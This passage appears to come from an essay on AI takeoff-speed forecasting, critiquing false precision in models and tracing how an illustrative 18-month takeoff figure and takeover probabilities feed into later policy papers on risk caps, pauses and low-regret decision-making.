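Davidson, one of the paper's authors, replied that the model was only four lines of code and that the paper was long because he had tried to estimate each input as well as possible. He argued that without the equations, the forecast would rest on the same guesses, but readers could not see what they implied or replace them with their own. He agreed that his ranges were probably too narrow, especially for how far software could improve before reaching its limits.

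Davidson had included more caveats in an earlier draft, but reviewers found them excessive. After the exchange, he removed "exactly" from a claim to analyse "exactly how big" the explosion might be. He also added warnings, including one about how uncertain the distance to the limits is.

Davidson is right that the equations help, because they show where a bad guess matters. For instance, the distance to the limits matters much only if r is high. The reader's objection therefore casts more doubt on the paper's estimate of the chance of compressing ten years of progress into one year than on its estimate for three years of progress.

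But the reader is right about the impression a formal model creates, and general caveats don't correct it. A caveat like "This model has many limitations" applies equally to an input that researchers have measured and to one that five people guessed. Labelling each input with its source (data, a survey or the author's judgement) would be more informative.

Simplifying a model doesn't eliminate false precision, although it can help with other problems. Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model, compared with 8 in his own. He accepts that complex models can be more accurate, but notes that they can also fit noise and are harder to understand. Forethought's model has only a few inputs, but it was still criticized for false precision because the evidence for some of them is so thin.

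### How an 18-month example became a policy input

Other authors can reuse a number without its caveats. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed ways for the United States to slow AI development. In one example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, from AI that fully automates coding to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group wrote that it was "highly uncertain" about takeoff speed and gave the figure "for the sake of example". In the same example, the chance of an AI takeover is 75 per cent at full speed and about 40 per cent under a system of risk limits.

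The post's suggested limit of roughly 1 per cent existential risk per company per month also seems to depend on the 18-month period. A total risk of 40 per cent, spread evenly over three companies and 18 months, is about 0.95 per cent per company per month. Over nine months it would be 1.9 per cent, and over 36 months about 0.5 per cent.

Two policy papers from November 2026 build on this example. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a limit on delay. In one policy it considers, a company spends a year only on safety research and then resumes development. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long two rival countries could keep an agreement to pause. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed development could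 catch up, and the less time its rival would have to respond.

Both papers use 18 months for their main results and repeat the analysis with 36 months in an appendix.

| Result | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum productivity of safety research for both promises to be possible, against the paper's fitted value | 57% | 50% |
| Loss of AI services to customers over five years, under the policy of a year's safety research | 13% | 43% |
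| Last month in which the countries would still cooperate | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Chance of catastrophe with a 24-month joint pause | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Chance of catastrophe with a 36-month joint pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

This change has little effect on the date on which cooperation fails, but it more than triples the cost to customers and roughly quadruples the remaining risk. Gan reports these differences openly, but the abstracts, which other people are most likely to quote, give results only for the 18-month case.

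Gan mostly presents the inputs as a scenario. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that the example's numbers "are not estimates", but earlier it says that the AI Futures Project "estimates" the takeoff period at 1.5 years. A reader who saw only the earlier passage would think the 1.5-year figure was firmer than the original post presented it to be.

The test also covers too little of the range. Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Model with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. The main case is at the slow end of the medians, and neither appendix includes a faster one. The slow case of 36 months is shorter than the lowest 90th percentile, so each of those forecasts gives more than a 10 per cent chance of a longer takeoff than any in either paper. Adding runs at 9 months and at 10 years would show whether the conclusions hold across most of the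 published range.

### Choosing policies without agreeing on the forecast

Decision-makers can compare policies without first agreeing on p. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, sets out a method for doing this. The analyst tests each policy in many plausible futures and looks for one that does tolerably well in nearly all of them, rather than the best policy for the most likely future. The analyst then looks for conditions in which the chosen policy fails, and adjusts it.

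A common measure in this kind of analysis is regret, or how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available alternative. A policy with low regret across all futures may not be the best choice in any single one.

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* illustrates the difference. It compares rules for slowing AI across ten versions of how safety research might work. In each version, the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent. The table shows how much each rule changes that chance, in percentage points.

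| Rule | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on monthly risk | 24 points higher | 74 points lower |
| AI research may use only older models | 12 points higher | 36 points lower |
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research | 15 points lower | 71 points lower |
| Pause in development, with the freed compute going to safety research | 21 points lower | 68 points lower |

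The cap has the best single result, so a regulator who was confident in the version of the model that produces it would choose the cap. But in the version where the cap raises the risk by 24 points, the pause lowers it by at least 21, so the cap's regret is at least 45 points. The pause is the safer choice for a regulator who doesn't know which version is true.

This conclusion depends on which futures the analyst includes. All ten versions assume an 18-month takeoff. When Gan makes safety research a hundredth as productive as the fitted value, the minimum compute shares raise the risk to almost 80 per cent instead of lowering it. But if the analyst adds more extreme futures, a policy that must succeed in all of them may sacrifice a lot to guard against something that will almost certainly not happen. Analysts still need probabilities, even rough ones, to decide which futures to take seriously.

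Some AI policy proposals already follow this reasoning. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe their 23 recommendations as "low-regret". In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the capacity to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They argue that this can reduce risk without slowing innovation much.

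Keeping options open works only if the evidence arrives while there is still time to use them. Growth data may become decisive too late for most preparations, so a government should decide beforehand what amount of weaker evidence would justify acting.

Sarma and colleagues recommend setting such triggers in advance. They suggest that planners rethink long timelines if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second trigger needs a clearer definition of "substantially automate". Anthropic's AI helps with most of the company's research tasks but completes none alone, so Anthropic could be well past the trigger or far from it, depending on the definition.

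### What a forecast should disclose

A forecast that depends on feedback should disclose:

- what outcome it predicts, with a definition precise enough for someone else to check
- the range for each feedback parameter, and whether it comes from data, a survey or judgement
- the median and at least two ranges, along with the share of runs that diverged and what the forecaster did with them
- the conditions it assumes, such as fixed compute or no deliberate slowdown, and how likely they are to hold
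- how the result changes when the most influential inputs are much lower and much higher
- the result from at least one model with different equations
- which headline numbers are estimates and which are only examples
- what evidence would make the forecaster change it, and in which direction.
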